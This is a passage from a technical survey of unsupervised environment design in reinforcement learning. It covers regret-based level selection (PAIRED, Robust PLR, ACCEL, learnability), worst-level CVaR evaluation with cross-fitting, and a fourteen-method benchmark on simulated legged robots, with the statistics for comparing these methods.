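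Regret can also be a better way to choose between finished policies. In one of the paper's examples, policy A earns 0 on both of two levels, while policy B earns 100 on one and −1 on the other. Under the worst-case rule, A is better because its lowest score is 0 and B's is −1. B is better under worst-case regret, because its regret is at most 1, compared with 100 for A. In another example, one policy earns 75 on each of five levels. Five rivals each earn 100 on four levels and 0 on the other, and the level with the 0 is different for each rival. Each rival has a higher equal-weight average than the steady policy (80 compared with 75), but the steady policy has a lower worst-case regret (25 compared with 100).

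Dennis and colleagues proved that the policy with the lowest worst-case regret succeeds on every level where success is possible, provided that some policy can do so and that the gap between the worst success and the best failure is larger than the spread of returns within either group. The maze reward in their experiments doesn't meet the second condition. An agent that reaches the goal at step $M$ of at most $T$ earns $1-0.9M/T$, so successes earn between 0.1 and almost 1, while failures earn 0. The spread among successes is about 0.9, but the gap is only 0.1. A designer who wants the guarantee could give more reward for reaching the goal and less for speed.

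### Estimating regret with a second agent

Dennis and colleagues' method, PAIRED, trains three networks together. The *protagonist* is the agent that the researchers want to improve, the *antagonist* is the second agent whose results stand in for the unknown best ones, and the adversary builds levels. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The adversary places the agent, the goal and up to 50 wall blocks on a 13-by-13 grid, one object at a time.
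2. The protagonist and the antagonist each play several episodes in the maze.
3. PAIRED subtracts the protagonist's average return from the antagonist's best return to estimate regret.
4. The adversary and the antagonist learn to raise this estimate, and the protagonist learns to lower it.

The paper also tried training the two agents on the ordinary maze reward, which led them to solve more complex mazes.

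The speed bonus in the maze reward helps difficulty increase gradually. With a limit of 250 steps, an antagonist that reaches the goal in 20 steps earns 0.93, and one that needs 150 steps earns 0.46. If the protagonist fails in both mazes, the adversary therefore gains about twice as much from the shorter one. Once the protagonist can solve short mazes, the adversary has to build longer ones.

Comparing the antagonist's best return with the protagonist's average return also gives a positive regret estimate when the two agents are equally good. Suppose both agents solve a maze half the time, earn 1 for each success and play four episodes each. The antagonist's best return is 1 unless it fails all four episodes, so its best return averages $1-0.5^4\approx0.94$. The protagonist's average return is 0.5, so the estimated regret is about 0.44.

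PAIRED's theoretical guarantee applies at a Nash equilibrium, where no network can do better by changing alone. If the adversary and the antagonist also can't do better by changing together, the protagonist has the lowest possible worst-case regret over the parameter space. Without this condition on joint changes, the protagonist is only guaranteed to do at least as well as the antagonist on every level, and it may still perform poorly if the antagonist is weak. Training is not guaranteed to reach either kind of equilibrium.

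In the original 2020 experiments, agents trained with PAIRED solved a human-designed labyrinth in 40% of attempts and a human-designed maze in 18%. Agents trained against a return-minimising adversary solved them in 10% and 0% of attempts, and agents trained by domain randomisation solved neither. Each figure comes from 50 attempts, ten for each of five training runs. The researchers had chosen the training settings using a different maze and labyrinth, so human ideas of a difficult maze influenced the method before the final test.

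### Replaying and editing levels

PAIRED's adversary is hard to train because it must place dozens of objects before it receives any reward. In *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) found that the adversary often produced simple tracks in a car-racing game that happened to suit the antagonist. Their alternative builds on Prioritised Level Replay (PLR), which generates levels at random and repeats the most promising ones.

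PLR keeps a store of the $K$ levels with the highest scores. In each episode, it replays a stored level with probability $p$ and otherwise generates a new one. It updates the level's score after the agent has played. According to *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2022), the choice among stored levels depends on both their scores and the age of those scores:

$$P_{\text{replay}}=(1-\rho)P_S+\rho P_C$$

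Here $P_S$ favours high scores, $P_C$ favours levels that the agent hasn't played for a long time, and $\rho$ sets the balance between them. $P_C$ is needed because a score from an early, weak version of the agent is a poor guide to its current ability.

Two scores are common, and both rely on the critic's estimates of future reward. *Positive value loss* measures how far an episode exceeds the critic's estimates:

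$$\text{score}=\operatorname{mean}_t\,\max(0,A_t),\qquad A_t=\delta_t+\gamma\lambda\,A_{t+1},\qquad \delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

$V(s)$ is the critic's estimate in state $s$, and $\delta_t$ is positive when step $t$ goes better than estimated. $A_t$ adds up these differences from step $t$ to the end of the episode, and the factor $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later steps. *Maximum Monte Carlo* instead compares the critic's estimates with $R_{\max}$, the highest return the agent has ever had on the level:

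$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\left(R_{\max}-V(s_t)\right)$$

The original PLR also trains on the new random levels, which weakens its guarantee. Jiang and colleagues showed that if a share $p$ of training uses levels with the highest true regret and the rest uses random levels, the worst-case regret at equilibrium can exceed the lowest possible value by up to

$$2(B^+-B^-)(1-p)$$

where $B^+$ and $B^-$ are the highest and lowest possible returns. If returns range from 0 to 1 and $p$ is 0.5, the excess can be as large as 1, so the guarantee is empty. With $p=0.95$, it is at most 0.1. Their version, Robust PLR, scores new levels but trains only on replayed ones. It uses less of the data it collects, yet the agents did better on unfamiliar mazes and racing tracks.

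*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduced ACCEL, which also edits the levels it replays. After the agent trains on a maze, ACCEL adds or removes a few blocks or moves the goal, tests the agent on the new maze without training, and stores the maze if its score is high. Starting from empty rooms, ACCEL produced mazes with more blocks and longer solutions than Robust PLR did. Averaged over the middle half of the results, its agents solved nearly all of the human-designed test mazes, compared with under 80% for Robust PLR.

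ACCEL assumes that similar levels have similar regret. This is often reasonable, but one extra block can close the only corridor to the goal and reduce regret from its maximum to zero. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) also points out that PLR and ACCEL both depend on random levels, and that ACCEL's edits are random too.

### What the usual scores measure

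The guarantees for these methods assume that the scores represent regret. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues tested this in *No Regrets* (2024) using JaxNav, where a simulated robot with a laser range sensor must drive to a goal without hitting obstacles. They collected 2,500 levels, spread evenly from those the policy never solved to those it always solved, and compared each level's score with its success rate.

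Maximum Monte Carlo rose slightly with the success rate, whereas a good estimate of regret should have fallen. It showed no relation to whether the agent solved a level only some of the time. Positive value loss was weakly related to this, but it varied so much that it also prioritized levels the agent had already mastered.

The researchers then examined the levels each method had stored during training. *Learnability* in the table is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is now the agent's success rate on a level. Its maximum is 0.25.

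| Levels | Mean success rate | Mean learnability |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 69% | 0.01 |
| PLR with positive value loss | 85% | 0.01 |
| PLR with maximum Monte Carlo | 84% | 0.02 |
| ACCEL with positive value loss | 94% | 0.01 |
| ACCEL with maximum Monte Carlo | 97% | 0.01 |
| Selected for learnability | 59% | 0.22 |

The levels stored by PLR and ACCEL were easier for their agents than random levels were for the agent in the first row. Part of this difference may be desirable, because random levels include unsolvable ones that a good method should drop. But the agent solved the typical stored level at least 95% of the time.

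Rutherford and colleagues suspect the critic is at fault, since a robot that sees only part of its surroundings can't estimate future reward well. The formula for maximum Monte Carlo also contributes. If success earns 1 and the agent always solves a level, but the critic estimates only 0.7, the score is 0.3 even though the true regret is 0. On a solvable level that the agent has never solved, $R_{\max}$ is 0 and the critic's estimate will be close to 0, so the score is about 0 even though the true regret is 1.

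Another experiment supports using regret itself to choose levels. A method with access to a solvability check scored each solvable level by the agent's failure rate, which is close to true regret in a pass-or-fail task. In JaxNav, this method did as well as selection by learnability. Without the check, it did badly because it concentrated on unsolvable levels.

Researchers are still looking for better estimates. In a deterministic environment, an agent could repeat the first part of an episode and then follow its usual policy. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) uses the highest return the agent could get this way as a lower bound on the best possible return. The bound holds for exact values, but a learned critic can overestimate them. *PACE* (2026) argues that positive value loss depends on the critic's errors and that return-based estimates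 have high variance. It proposes scoring levels by how much they change the policy's parameters.

### Training on levels the agent sometimes solves

Rutherford and colleagues' own method, Sampling for Learnability, doesn't estimate regret at all. With its default settings, it runs the policy on 5,000 random levels and keeps the 1,000 with the highest $p(1-p)$. It then trains for 50 updates, with half the levels from this set and half generated at random, before drawing a new set. The formula multiplies the chance of a successful episode to learn from, $p$, by the room for improvement, $1-p$. Three solvable levels show how it differs from regret:

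| Level | Success rate | Regret | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty hall | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Two sharp corners | 0.50 | 0.50 | **0.25** |
| Narrow spiral | 0.02 | **0.98** | 0.02 |

Regret selects the spiral and learnability selects the corners. The corners may well be better for training, since the agent almost never succeeds in the spiral and so has few successes to learn from. But the spiral is the most informative of the three levels for a test, and learnability ranks it no higher than the empty hall. If the policy gets only ten attempts at the spiral, there is a $0.98^{10}$, or about 82%, chance that it fails them all, in which case the level's estimated learnability is zero.

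On the usual hand-designed Minigrid mazes, most methods did about equally well. The advantage of learnability appeared when each policy was tested on its worst levels from a large random sample, as the next section describes. Some of the gain remained without the exact formula. In JaxNav and XLand-MiniGrid, a version that gave the same score to every level the agent sometimes solves also beat the existing UED methods, though by less.

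Learnability applies only to tasks that end in success or failure and have deterministic environments. If the goal is behind a door that locks at random in half of all episodes, even the best policy succeeds only half the time, so the level keeps the maximum learnability of 0.25 when there is nothing left to learn. Rutherford and colleagues suggest using the variance of returns when rewards aren't pass-or-fail, but this measure would have the same problem in environments with random events.

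Chance also causes problems when selection changes how often a hidden condition occurs. Suppose a driving agent can't see ice, and 10% of the real tracks are icy. The agent crashes on ice, so a selection method might raise the share of icy training tracks to 60%. The agent would then learn to drive everywhere as if ice were likely, which is too cautious for the real tracks. Jiang calls this curriculum-induced covariate shift and tests a correction for it on icy racing tracks.

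### Building systems whose best policy is known

Regret is easy to calculate when the best policy is known, and it's possible to design systems for which it is. Ibrahim, Ouerdane and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning via Stochastic Converse Optimality*, reverse the usual order of work. A designer normally fixes the dynamics and then looks for the best policy. Ibrahim and colleagues first choose the lowest achievable cost from each state, $V^*(s)$, and then solve for dynamics that make it correct. In their systems, the next state $s'$ is

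$$s'=f(s)+g(s)\,a+w$$

where $f$ is how the state changes by itself, $g$ is the effect of the action $a$ and $w$ is random noise. The function $f$ must satisfy

$$V^*(s)=\min_a\left\{c(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[V^*(s')\right]\right\}$$

where $c(s,a)$ is the cost of one step. The equation requires the lowest total cost to equal the cost of the best action now plus the discounted cost of what follows.

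For example, suppose the state is a single number, the cost is $s^2+a^2$, the discount factor is 0.9, $g=1$, and there is no noise. If we choose $V^*(s)=2s^2$, solving the equation gives $f(s)\approx1.25s$, so the state grows if the agent does nothing, and the best action is about $-0.80s$. A policy that always chooses $-0.5s$ has a total cost of about $2.51s^2$, so its regret is $0.51s^2$, or about 26% of the optimal cost. Calculating this regret requires no second agent or critic.

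Ibrahim and colleagues built simulated robot arms and vehicles in this way and trained five standard algorithms on them. For the arms, they used either varied starting states or a single fixed one. The table gives each policy's excess cost as a multiple of the optimal cost.

| Algorithm | Varied starts | One fixed start |
|---|---|---|
| TD3 | **59** | 1,530 |
| SAC | 165 | 1,510 |
| PPO | 332 | **65** |
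| DDPG | 2,290 | 648 |
| A2C | 2,360 | 1,110 |

TD3 goes from first place to last when the starting state is fixed. Its lead over PPO with varied starts is uncertain because their 95% intervals overlap, but PPO's lead with a fixed start is clear. The starting states affected training as well as testing, so the reversal isn't due to the test distribution alone. Even the best policy in each column had about 60 times the known optimal cost, which a ranking alone would not show.

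These systems are less varied than the usual RL test tasks. The action must enter the equation linearly, the noise is Gaussian and independent from step to step, and the costs are quadratic. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that good results on these systems don't guarantee robustness when the assumptions fail. But the systems could be used to check regret estimates, since there is little reason to trust a score in a maze if it fails to track exact regret here.

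### What the designer still controls

A selection algorithm can only choose among levels that the designer has made possible. ACCEL's maze edits add blocks, remove blocks or move the goal, so they can never produce a locked door.

The way a designer describes the space of levels also matters. Dennis and colleagues tried a version of PAIRED in which the adversary moved through the grid square by square and chose what to put in each. It could build mazes much like those of the original, and could use more blocks. But the agents learned to solve paths of only about 2 steps on average, compared with about 15 in the original. The researchers think an untrained adversary of this kind mostly builds impossible mazes, so neither agent succeeds and there is no regret to learn from.

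The designer also decides what counts as solvable. In JaxNav's test with four robots, Rutherford and colleagues checked that each robot had a path to its own goal. This check doesn't rule out levels where two robots meet head-on in a corridor with no room to pass. If such levels occur, every policy loses points on them, and an evaluator may mistake an impossible level for a weakness in the policy.

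UED methods usually keep the task fixed and vary only the level. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues, 2025) introduced ATLAS, which selects both together. Its tasks are instructions with up to five steps, such as "go to a ball, then go to a red square", and its levels are grids with one to six rooms. ATLAS applies Robust PLR or ACCEL to pairs of a task and a level. Its version of ACCEL can edit the instruction, the rooms and the objects.

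When the researchers drew tasks and levels independently, only 2.7% of the pairs were solvable. In an impossible pair, for example, the instruction might mention a red door when the level has no doors. Domain randomisation then produced agents that solved almost nothing, while Robust PLR and ACCEL gradually filled their stores with solvable pairs and did far better.

The researchers then changed the generator so that instructions mentioned only objects in the level. This raised the share of solvable pairs to 83.4%, and domain randomisation caught up with the other methods, solving about 92% of 150 hand-designed problems. Robust PLR and ACCEL improved by only 1 to 3%. Most of their earlier advantage had evidently come from avoiding unsolvable pairs, which one rule in the generator could also do. A comparison of training methods therefore depends heavily on how many unsolvable levels the designer's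 generator produces.

### Selection by regret and the wrong goal

Regret-based selection may also help with shortcuts like the one in CoinRun, where agents learned to run to the end of the level instead of to the coin. Suppose the coin is somewhere else in 1% of training levels. A policy that ignores the coin loses at most 1 percentage point of average success, so ordinary training does little to correct the mistake. But its regret on one of those levels can be as high as 1, and a method that selects for regret will replay that level until the agent learns to find the coin.

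*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) develops this argument. It calls a level "distinguishing" if the intended goal and the shortcut lead to different behaviour there. In its grid-world experiments, agents trained by regret-based methods were more likely to pursue the intended goal than agents trained on a fixed distribution, but they didn't always pursue it.

The method can't help if the generator never produces a distinguishing level. Robust PLR replays only levels it has already drawn, and in these experiments ACCEL's edits never turned an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. The designer must still give the coin's position some chance to vary, but doesn't have to guess how often it should vary, because the share of varied levels can be much smaller than ordinary training would need.

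### Searching for failures of a finished policy

An evaluator can use the same tools on a policy that has stopped learning. Uesato and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, argued that standard testing is a very inefficient way to find rare, catastrophic failures and can create a false sense of safety. If a policy fails in one of every 10,000 episodes, a test of 1,000 random episodes has about a 90% chance of finding no failures. Uesato and colleagues proposed using an adversary to search for failures instead.

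In the study of motor faults described earlier, searching for harmful faults lowered returns much more than choosing faults at random. On HalfCheetah, random faults reduced the average return of the offline methods from 10,814 to 7,756. When an algorithm searched for the most harmful faults of the same maximum size, the average return fell to 595.

A search that only looks for the worst result may keep finding the same mistake. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (2024) introduced MADRID to find many different mistakes. It tests TiZero, a set of agents that play simulated 11-a-side football. MADRID sorts its records into cells by the ball's position and the reference policy being compared with TiZero. It generates variations of match situations and searches in every cell for those with high regret, where the reference policy does much better than TiZero from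 the same situation.

The 2025 thesis *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* reports that the search revealed previously unnoticed weaknesses in TiZero, including poor finishing and mistakes involving the offside rule. It then applies the approach to large language models to search for varied prompts that cause bad answers. The designer's choices still limit what such a search can find. A mistake that all the reference policies share produces no regret, and cells based on ball position don't ensure variety in anything else, such as the number of defenders.

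A failure found by a search proves that a weakness exists, but it doesn't show how often the policy will fail. If one search finds 200 failures and another finds 20, the difference may only reflect how long each ran. Estimating a failure rate requires levels drawn with known probabilities. For example, if a policy has no failures in 3,000 random episodes, an evaluator can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 0.1%. An evaluator can also combine the two methods, using a search to find a problem near the offside line and then sampling random situations there to measure how often the policy fails. If it fails in 30% of them and such situations make up 2% of play, the weakness causes failures in 0.6% of all situations.

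Levels found by searching for one policy's failures make an unfair test for comparing policies, as do ranges tuned to one agent. Suppose policies E and F each fail on 5% of levels, and their failures are unrelated. An evaluator builds a benchmark from 100 levels on which E fails. E scores 0% and F scores about 95%, although they are equally good. Adding 100 levels on which F fails would bring both scores to about 48%. The comparison would then be fair, but both scores would still be far below the 95% that each policy would achieve on ordinary levels.

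## Scoring the worst levels and comparing methods

A test set built from one policy's failures favours other policies. Randomly drawn levels avoid this bias, but averaging over them can hide most of the failures. Rutherford and colleagues found that all methods had about the same average success on random JaxNav levels because every method solved most of them. The methods differed on a small share of hard levels. To measure that difference, they introduced a test based on CVaR, the average success over the worst X% of levels.

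### The CVaR test

The test has five steps:

1. Draw 10,000 levels at random, keeping only those where the goal is reachable.
2. Run the policy for 10 episodes on each level.
3. Find the $\alpha$% of levels with the lowest success rates.
4. Run the policy again on those levels.
5. Average the success rates from the second run.

With $\alpha=1$ the score is the average over the policy's 100 worst levels, and with $\alpha=100$ it is the ordinary average over all levels. Rutherford and colleagues plot the score for many values of $\alpha$ and repeat the test on each of five or ten training runs per method. Policies differ in which levels they do worst on, so the scores of two policies usually come from different levels.

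Rutherford and colleagues grant that hand-designed levels show how agents do on tasks that matter to people, but they object that the levels are arbitrary, so a score on them doesn't represent performance in general. They add that such levels don't test the main claim of UED research, that its agents cope with the worst solvable levels. A dozen hand-drawn mazes may include none of an agent's worst ones.

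In Minigrid, most methods tied on the hand-designed mazes, but agents trained by Sampling for Learnability did significantly better than all the others on the worst random mazes. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues saw a similar pattern with problems that each pair a task with a level. ACCEL and Robust PLR scored about the same on 150 hand-designed problems and on average over random ones, but ACCEL usually did better on the worst random problems.

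### Why the worst levels need a second run

A level can end up among the worst because it is hard or because the policy was unlucky there. Suppose a policy succeeds half the time on every level, so that no level is harder than another, and gets four episodes on each. The number of successes $k$ follows a binomial distribution:

$$P(k)=\binom{4}{k}\left(\tfrac12\right)^4$$

The policy fails all four episodes on 1/16 of the levels, or 6.25%, and succeeds exactly once on another 25%. The worst quarter therefore consists of all the levels with no success and enough levels with one success to fill the remaining 18.75%. Its average success rate is

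$$\frac{0.0625\times0+0.1875\times0.25}{0.25}\approx0.19$$

The true rate on these levels is 0.5, the same as on all the others. Running more episodes reduces the error but doesn't remove it. With ten episodes per level, the worst quarter of levels would appear to score 0.30, and the worst 1% only 0.09.

The error can also change a ranking. Suppose G is the policy above, and policy H always solves 80% of levels and never solves the rest. H's worst quarter is four-fifths levels it never solves and one-fifth levels it always solves, so it scores 0.20 however many times it is tested. Using the same episodes to rank and score the levels gives G 0.19, which puts it below H, although G's true score is 0.50.

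New episodes solve this problem because bad luck in the first run doesn't affect the second. A related method, *cross-fitting*, needs no extra episodes. Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026), in *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, ran every level in two passes of four episodes. They ranked the levels on the first pass and scored them on the second, then did the reverse and averaged the two scores. In a simulation with 2,000 levels and a true success rate of 0.5, the score was 0.19 when the same pass was used for both ranking and scoring, and 0.49 with cross-fitting.

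Cross-fitting, which ranks levels on one run and scores them on a second, tends to overestimate the score on the worst levels. Suppose a policy succeeds 25% of the time on a quarter of the levels and 75% of the time on the others. The worst quarter should score 0.25. But if the levels are ranked on four episodes each, about 23% of those in the apparent worst quarter will be easier levels that landed there by chance. The selected levels would then score 0.37 on average in the second run, compared with 0.20 in the first. Ranking on ten episodes per level lowers the second run's average to 0.29. In general, the first run is too low on average and the second too high, so publishing both gives readers a rough range for the true value.

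Evaluators could also rank levels by their features instead of by scores from a handful of episodes. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) describes a procedure like this for predictive models. It splits the data into parts, uses all but one to learn which cases the model is likely to handle badly, and measures performance on the remaining part. It also gives confidence intervals. For a walking robot, such a procedure could pool evidence from hundreds of similar levels to learn that the robot does badly on steep slopes with wide gaps. It would miss a level that is hard for a reason the features don't describe.

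### When a policy never fails

Some policies pass every test episode, and then there are no worst levels to rank. The test still limits how often the policy can fail. If the true failure rate is $f$, the chance of no failures on $n$ independently drawn levels, with one episode each, is $(1-f)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence:

$$(1-f)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad f\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

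For 3,000 levels, this gives the limit of about 0.1% mentioned earlier. Ten episodes on each of 300 levels wouldn't support the same limit, because a policy that can't solve a level may fail all ten episodes there, and a sample of 300 levels can easily omit a rare kind of level.

The bound holds only for the distribution that produced the levels. Suppose a robot always fails on wet metal ramps, which appear in 0.01% of the generator's levels. The robot will probably pass a test of 3,000 levels, and the bound is correct for the generator's levels. But in a shipyard where 5% of routes include these ramps, it will fail on at least 5% of routes.

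### Fourteen training methods on five robots

In October 2026, Gilewicz and colleagues published a benchmark for comparing random levels with structured ones on a large scale. They trained five simulated four-legged robots with each of 14 methods of choosing training levels, and repeated each combination five times, for a total of 350 training runs.

Eight numbers describe each terrain:

| Parameter | Range |
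|---|---|
| Height of bumps | 0 to 10 cm |
| Distance between bumps | 0.2 to 1 m |
| Slope | −20° to +18° |
| Step height of stairs | −8 to +5 cm |
| Step width of stairs | 15 to 60 cm |
| Gap width | 0 to 6 cm |
| Block height | 0 to 6 cm |
| Block size | 15 to 60 cm |

The lengths scale with the size of the robot. Another setting makes a terrain flatter, and the main results use random levels at a quarter of full difficulty. The robots can't see the terrain. An episode counts as a success if the robot never falls and ends far enough from its starting point. The seven held-out terrain families, which no method trained on, are stairs up, stairs down, slopes up, slopes down, trenches, waves and blocks, each at four strengths.

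The table shows success rates in per cent. Domain randomisation here means training on random levels at full difficulty.

| Robot | Domain randomisation, random levels | Best on random levels | Best on held-out terrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| W01-TEK | 84.5 | ACCEL-grow, 91.2 | ACCEL-grow, 59.0 |
| Go1 | 34.9 | ACCEL-LP, 64.0 | Terrain-CL, 45.8 |
| Go2 | 20.0 | Terrain-CL, 34.1 | ACCEL, 33.4 |
| Barkour | 20.9 | Terrain-CL, 60.1 | SFL, 45.2 |
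| Spot | 14.9 | PAIRED+BiBC, 17.9 | PAIRED+BiBC, 23.2 |

Terrain-CL, a standard curriculum for legged robots, makes a terrain harder once the robot succeeds on it at least half the time. ACCEL-grow and ACCEL-LP are variants of ACCEL. SFL is Robust PLR with learnability as its score, and PAIRED+BiBC is PAIRED with two agents that also imitate each other.

On Go1, Go2 and Barkour, the best method on random levels is not the best on held-out terrain. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because on each of these robots some method is statistically indistinguishable from the leader on both sets. On Go1, for instance, Terrain-CL leads on held-out terrain and is only 1.7 points behind on random levels. The results for single methods on Barkour are much clearer:

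| Method | Random levels | Worst quarter of random levels | Held-out terrain | Widest gap crossed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrain-CL | 60.1 | 51.9 | 42.8 | 1.4 cm |
| Domain randomisation, easy levels | 59.5 | 48.4 | 28.3 | 1.5 cm |
| ACCEL-LP | 59.0 | 49.2 | 30.1 | 1.5 cm |
| Robust PLR | 33.5 | 21.7 | 37.0 | 0 |
| SFL | 31.1 | 19.4 | **45.2** | 0 |
| Domain randomisation, full difficulty | 20.9 | 13.4 | 22.3 | 0 |

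ACCEL-LP and Terrain-CL score about a point apart on random levels but almost 13 points apart on held-out terrain. SFL scores 28 points below ACCEL-LP on random levels but 15 points above it on held-out terrain. Scoring only the worst quarter of the random levels, with cross-fitting, would not have revealed this reversal, because it puts SFL even further behind in relative terms.

The last column, which comes from a separate test with gaps as the only obstacle, suggests an explanation. At a quarter of full difficulty, nearly every random level has gaps, up to 1.5 cm wide. The six methods whose Barkour policies could cross any gap in the separate test scored between 51% and 60% on random levels, and the eight that couldn't scored between 21% and 36%. Scores on random levels therefore seem to depend largely on whether Barkour can step over a narrow gap. On held-out terrain, gaps appear in only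 one family of seven, and there they are at least 5 cm wide, probably too wide for any of these policies. Slopes and stairs make up four of the seven families. SFL's policies climbed slopes of 18° and steps of 4.4 cm, compared with 13.7° and 3.5 cm for ACCEL-LP. The random levels had no slope steeper than 5°, so this advantage did little for SFL's score on them, and reweighting those levels couldn't reveal it.

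### The robot that set the ranges

Gilewicz and colleagues chose the terrain ranges using the W01-TEK robot so that random levels would be neither trivial nor mostly unsolvable for it. Domain randomisation succeeded on 84.5% of random levels with W01-TEK and on 14.9% to 34.9% with the other four robots. At full difficulty, the best method reached 43.5% on W01-TEK, 19.1% on Go1 and at most 5.0% on the other three. This is why the main results use easier levels.

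Not all of this difference comes from the ranges. W01-TEK has an unusual leg mechanism, and some walking commands include so much turning that even a perfect walker would cover the required distance on only 62% of Spot's levels and about 70% of Go1's and Go2's. Barkour is a better comparison because a perfect walker would cover the distance on 95% of its levels. On flat ground, domain randomisation succeeds 87.3% of the time with W01-TEK and 90.9% with Barkour. On the random levels, its success rate falls by about 3 percentage points with W01-TEK and 70 with Barkour. Even after scaling for size, terrain that mildly disturbs one robot can be nearly impassable for another.

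The training range matters just as much. On Go1, Robust PLR scores 45.9% on random levels, compared with 34.9% for plain domain randomisation. But domain randomisation with training on easy levels and no selection scores 61.6%. A paper that compared Robust PLR only with full-difficulty randomisation would credit selection with a gain, but miss that training on easy levels is simpler and gives a larger one.

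Gilewicz and colleagues report a "top group" for each robot and set of levels: the best method and all those not significantly worse. Terrain-CL is in 13 of 20 top groups, ACCEL is in 11 and full-difficulty domain randomisation is in none. These counts need some caution because each comparison uses five training runs per method, and a method with erratic runs can stay in a top group because its average is so uncertain. On W01-TEK's random levels, PAIRED+BiBC is in the top group with an average of 70.3% and a standard deviation of 26.4 points, while domain randomisation on easy levels is left out despite averaging 90.2% with a standard deviation of 0.7.

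There is also no correction for multiple comparisons. Twenty sets with 13 comparisons each make 260 tests, and at the usual 5% threshold, about 13 would wrongly exclude a method even if all methods were equally good. The real number would be higher, because each test compares a method with the top scorer of 14, which in that case would lead only by luck. Training length is also fixed, at 300 million steps for W01-TEK and a billion for the others. On Go1 and Barkour, success was still rising when training stopped, so longer training could change the ranking. The 13-point gap on Barkour's held-out terrain is about four times the standard deviation between runs, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

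### Comparing methods level by level

Two policies can have the same average success rate for different reasons. Suppose policies J and K each succeed in 50% of attempts. Both might solve every level half the time, or J might solve every level with stairs and fail every level with gaps, while K does the opposite. In the second case, anyone who knows whether the robot will face stairs or gaps has a strong reason to choose one policy over the other.

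Rutherford and colleagues therefore compare methods on each level separately. They average each method's success rate on a level over its training runs, then count how many levels have each pair of averages, such as 90% for one method and 40% for the other. In JaxNav, all methods solved many of the levels. On the remaining levels, Sampling for Learnability outperformed the other methods more often than they outperformed it.

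Gilewicz and colleagues add a check for chance. Each method gets 40 episodes per level, eight for each of five runs. They calculate the average absolute difference between two methods' success rates, so that wins and losses don't cancel out, and compare it with the difference that random variation would produce between two identical policies. If both succeed half the time, this is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\cdot\sqrt{\frac{2\times0.5\times0.5}{40}}\approx0.09$$

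An average difference of 9 percentage points per level can thus come from luck within episodes alone. A larger difference shows that the two groups of policies behave differently, but not necessarily that the methods do. The calculation doesn't account for chance in training, which would make even two groups of five runs of the same method differ. Comparing a method with a second set of its own runs would be a useful control.

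### Combining results across tasks

To compare methods over a whole suite, many researchers now use the *interquartile mean*. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommend pooling the scores from all tasks and runs, dropping the lowest and highest quarters, and averaging the middle half. Extreme scores on a few tasks can dominate an ordinary mean. The median wouldn't change even if the scores on almost half the tasks were zero, and it varies a lot from one set of runs to another.

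Agarwal and colleagues showed how much median scores vary by training five algorithms 100 times each on the 26 games of Atari 100K, where most papers had used three or five runs. Reliable comparisons of medians needed about 50 to 100 runs. Even with 100 runs in each set, the medians of two sets of runs from the same algorithm could differ by 20%. Interquartile means were much more stable. Agarwal and colleagues also recommend confidence intervals from a *stratified bootstrap*, which repeatedly draws at random from each task's runs and recalculates the score. With only three runs, these intervals are too narrow.

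The interquartile mean suits comparisons of typical performance, but it is a poor measure of robustness because it discards the worst quarter. Take two policies tested on eight terrains:

| | Scores | Interquartile mean | Worst quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy L | 0, 0, 0.6, 0.6, 0.8, 0.8, 1, 1 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Policy M | 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.8, 0.8, 1, 1 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

To combine scores across robots or games, the designer also has to choose reference scores. Gilewicz and colleagues give the worst method on each robot a 0 and the best a 1. The 14 methods span 3.8 percentage points on Spot's random levels and 39.2 on Barkour's, so a one-point difference on Spot counts about ten times as much as one on Barkour.

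The scale also depends on which methods are compared. PAIRED+BiBC's average of 70.3% sets the zero for W01-TEK, where full-difficulty domain randomisation gets a scaled score of 0.68. Without PAIRED+BiBC, the zero would rise to 80.5% and the same policies would score 0.37. Gilewicz and colleagues put these combined scores in an appendix and base their conclusions on comparisons within each robot, which is safer.

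### Is random sampling less arbitrary?

Rutherford and colleagues object to hand-designed levels because someone chose them, but someone also chose the generator, which determines which levels a random sample can contain and how likely each one is. The Minigrid mazes in their main test have 60 walls. When they sampled mazes with up to 30 walls, as reported in their appendix, Sampling for Learnability lost its clear lead, and the methods scored nearly the same even on their worst levels. In JaxNav the lead survived a similar change, since steering a robot around even a few obstacles is difficult. The Minigrid conclusion is therefore about mazes with 60 walls, and there is no general reason to test on that number rather than another.

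A score based on the worst levels also depends on the weights. If a designer doubles the share of easy levels, the worst 1% comes from a smaller pool of hard ones, and its composition changes. Levels that the generator almost never produces may be missing from the sample, and then they can't count among the worst. By the earlier calculation, about one random maze in 29,000 has a wall with a single gap, so a sample of 10,000 has a 71% chance of containing none.

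The solvability filter is another choice. Some filter is necessary, because if 5% of levels are impossible, every policy scores zero on its worst 5%. In a maze, a program can check whether a path exists. No such check exists for a walking robot, so Gilewicz and colleagues also report results for levels that at least one of their policies solved at least once in a separate pass. As they point out, this set depends on which policies were tested. Terrain-CL solves 5.0% of Barkour's full-difficulty levels and 8.8% of those that count as solvable, which implies that about 57% of levels passed the filter. Adding a method that could solve all the other levels would lower Terrain-CL's score from 8.8% to 5.0% without any change in its policies.

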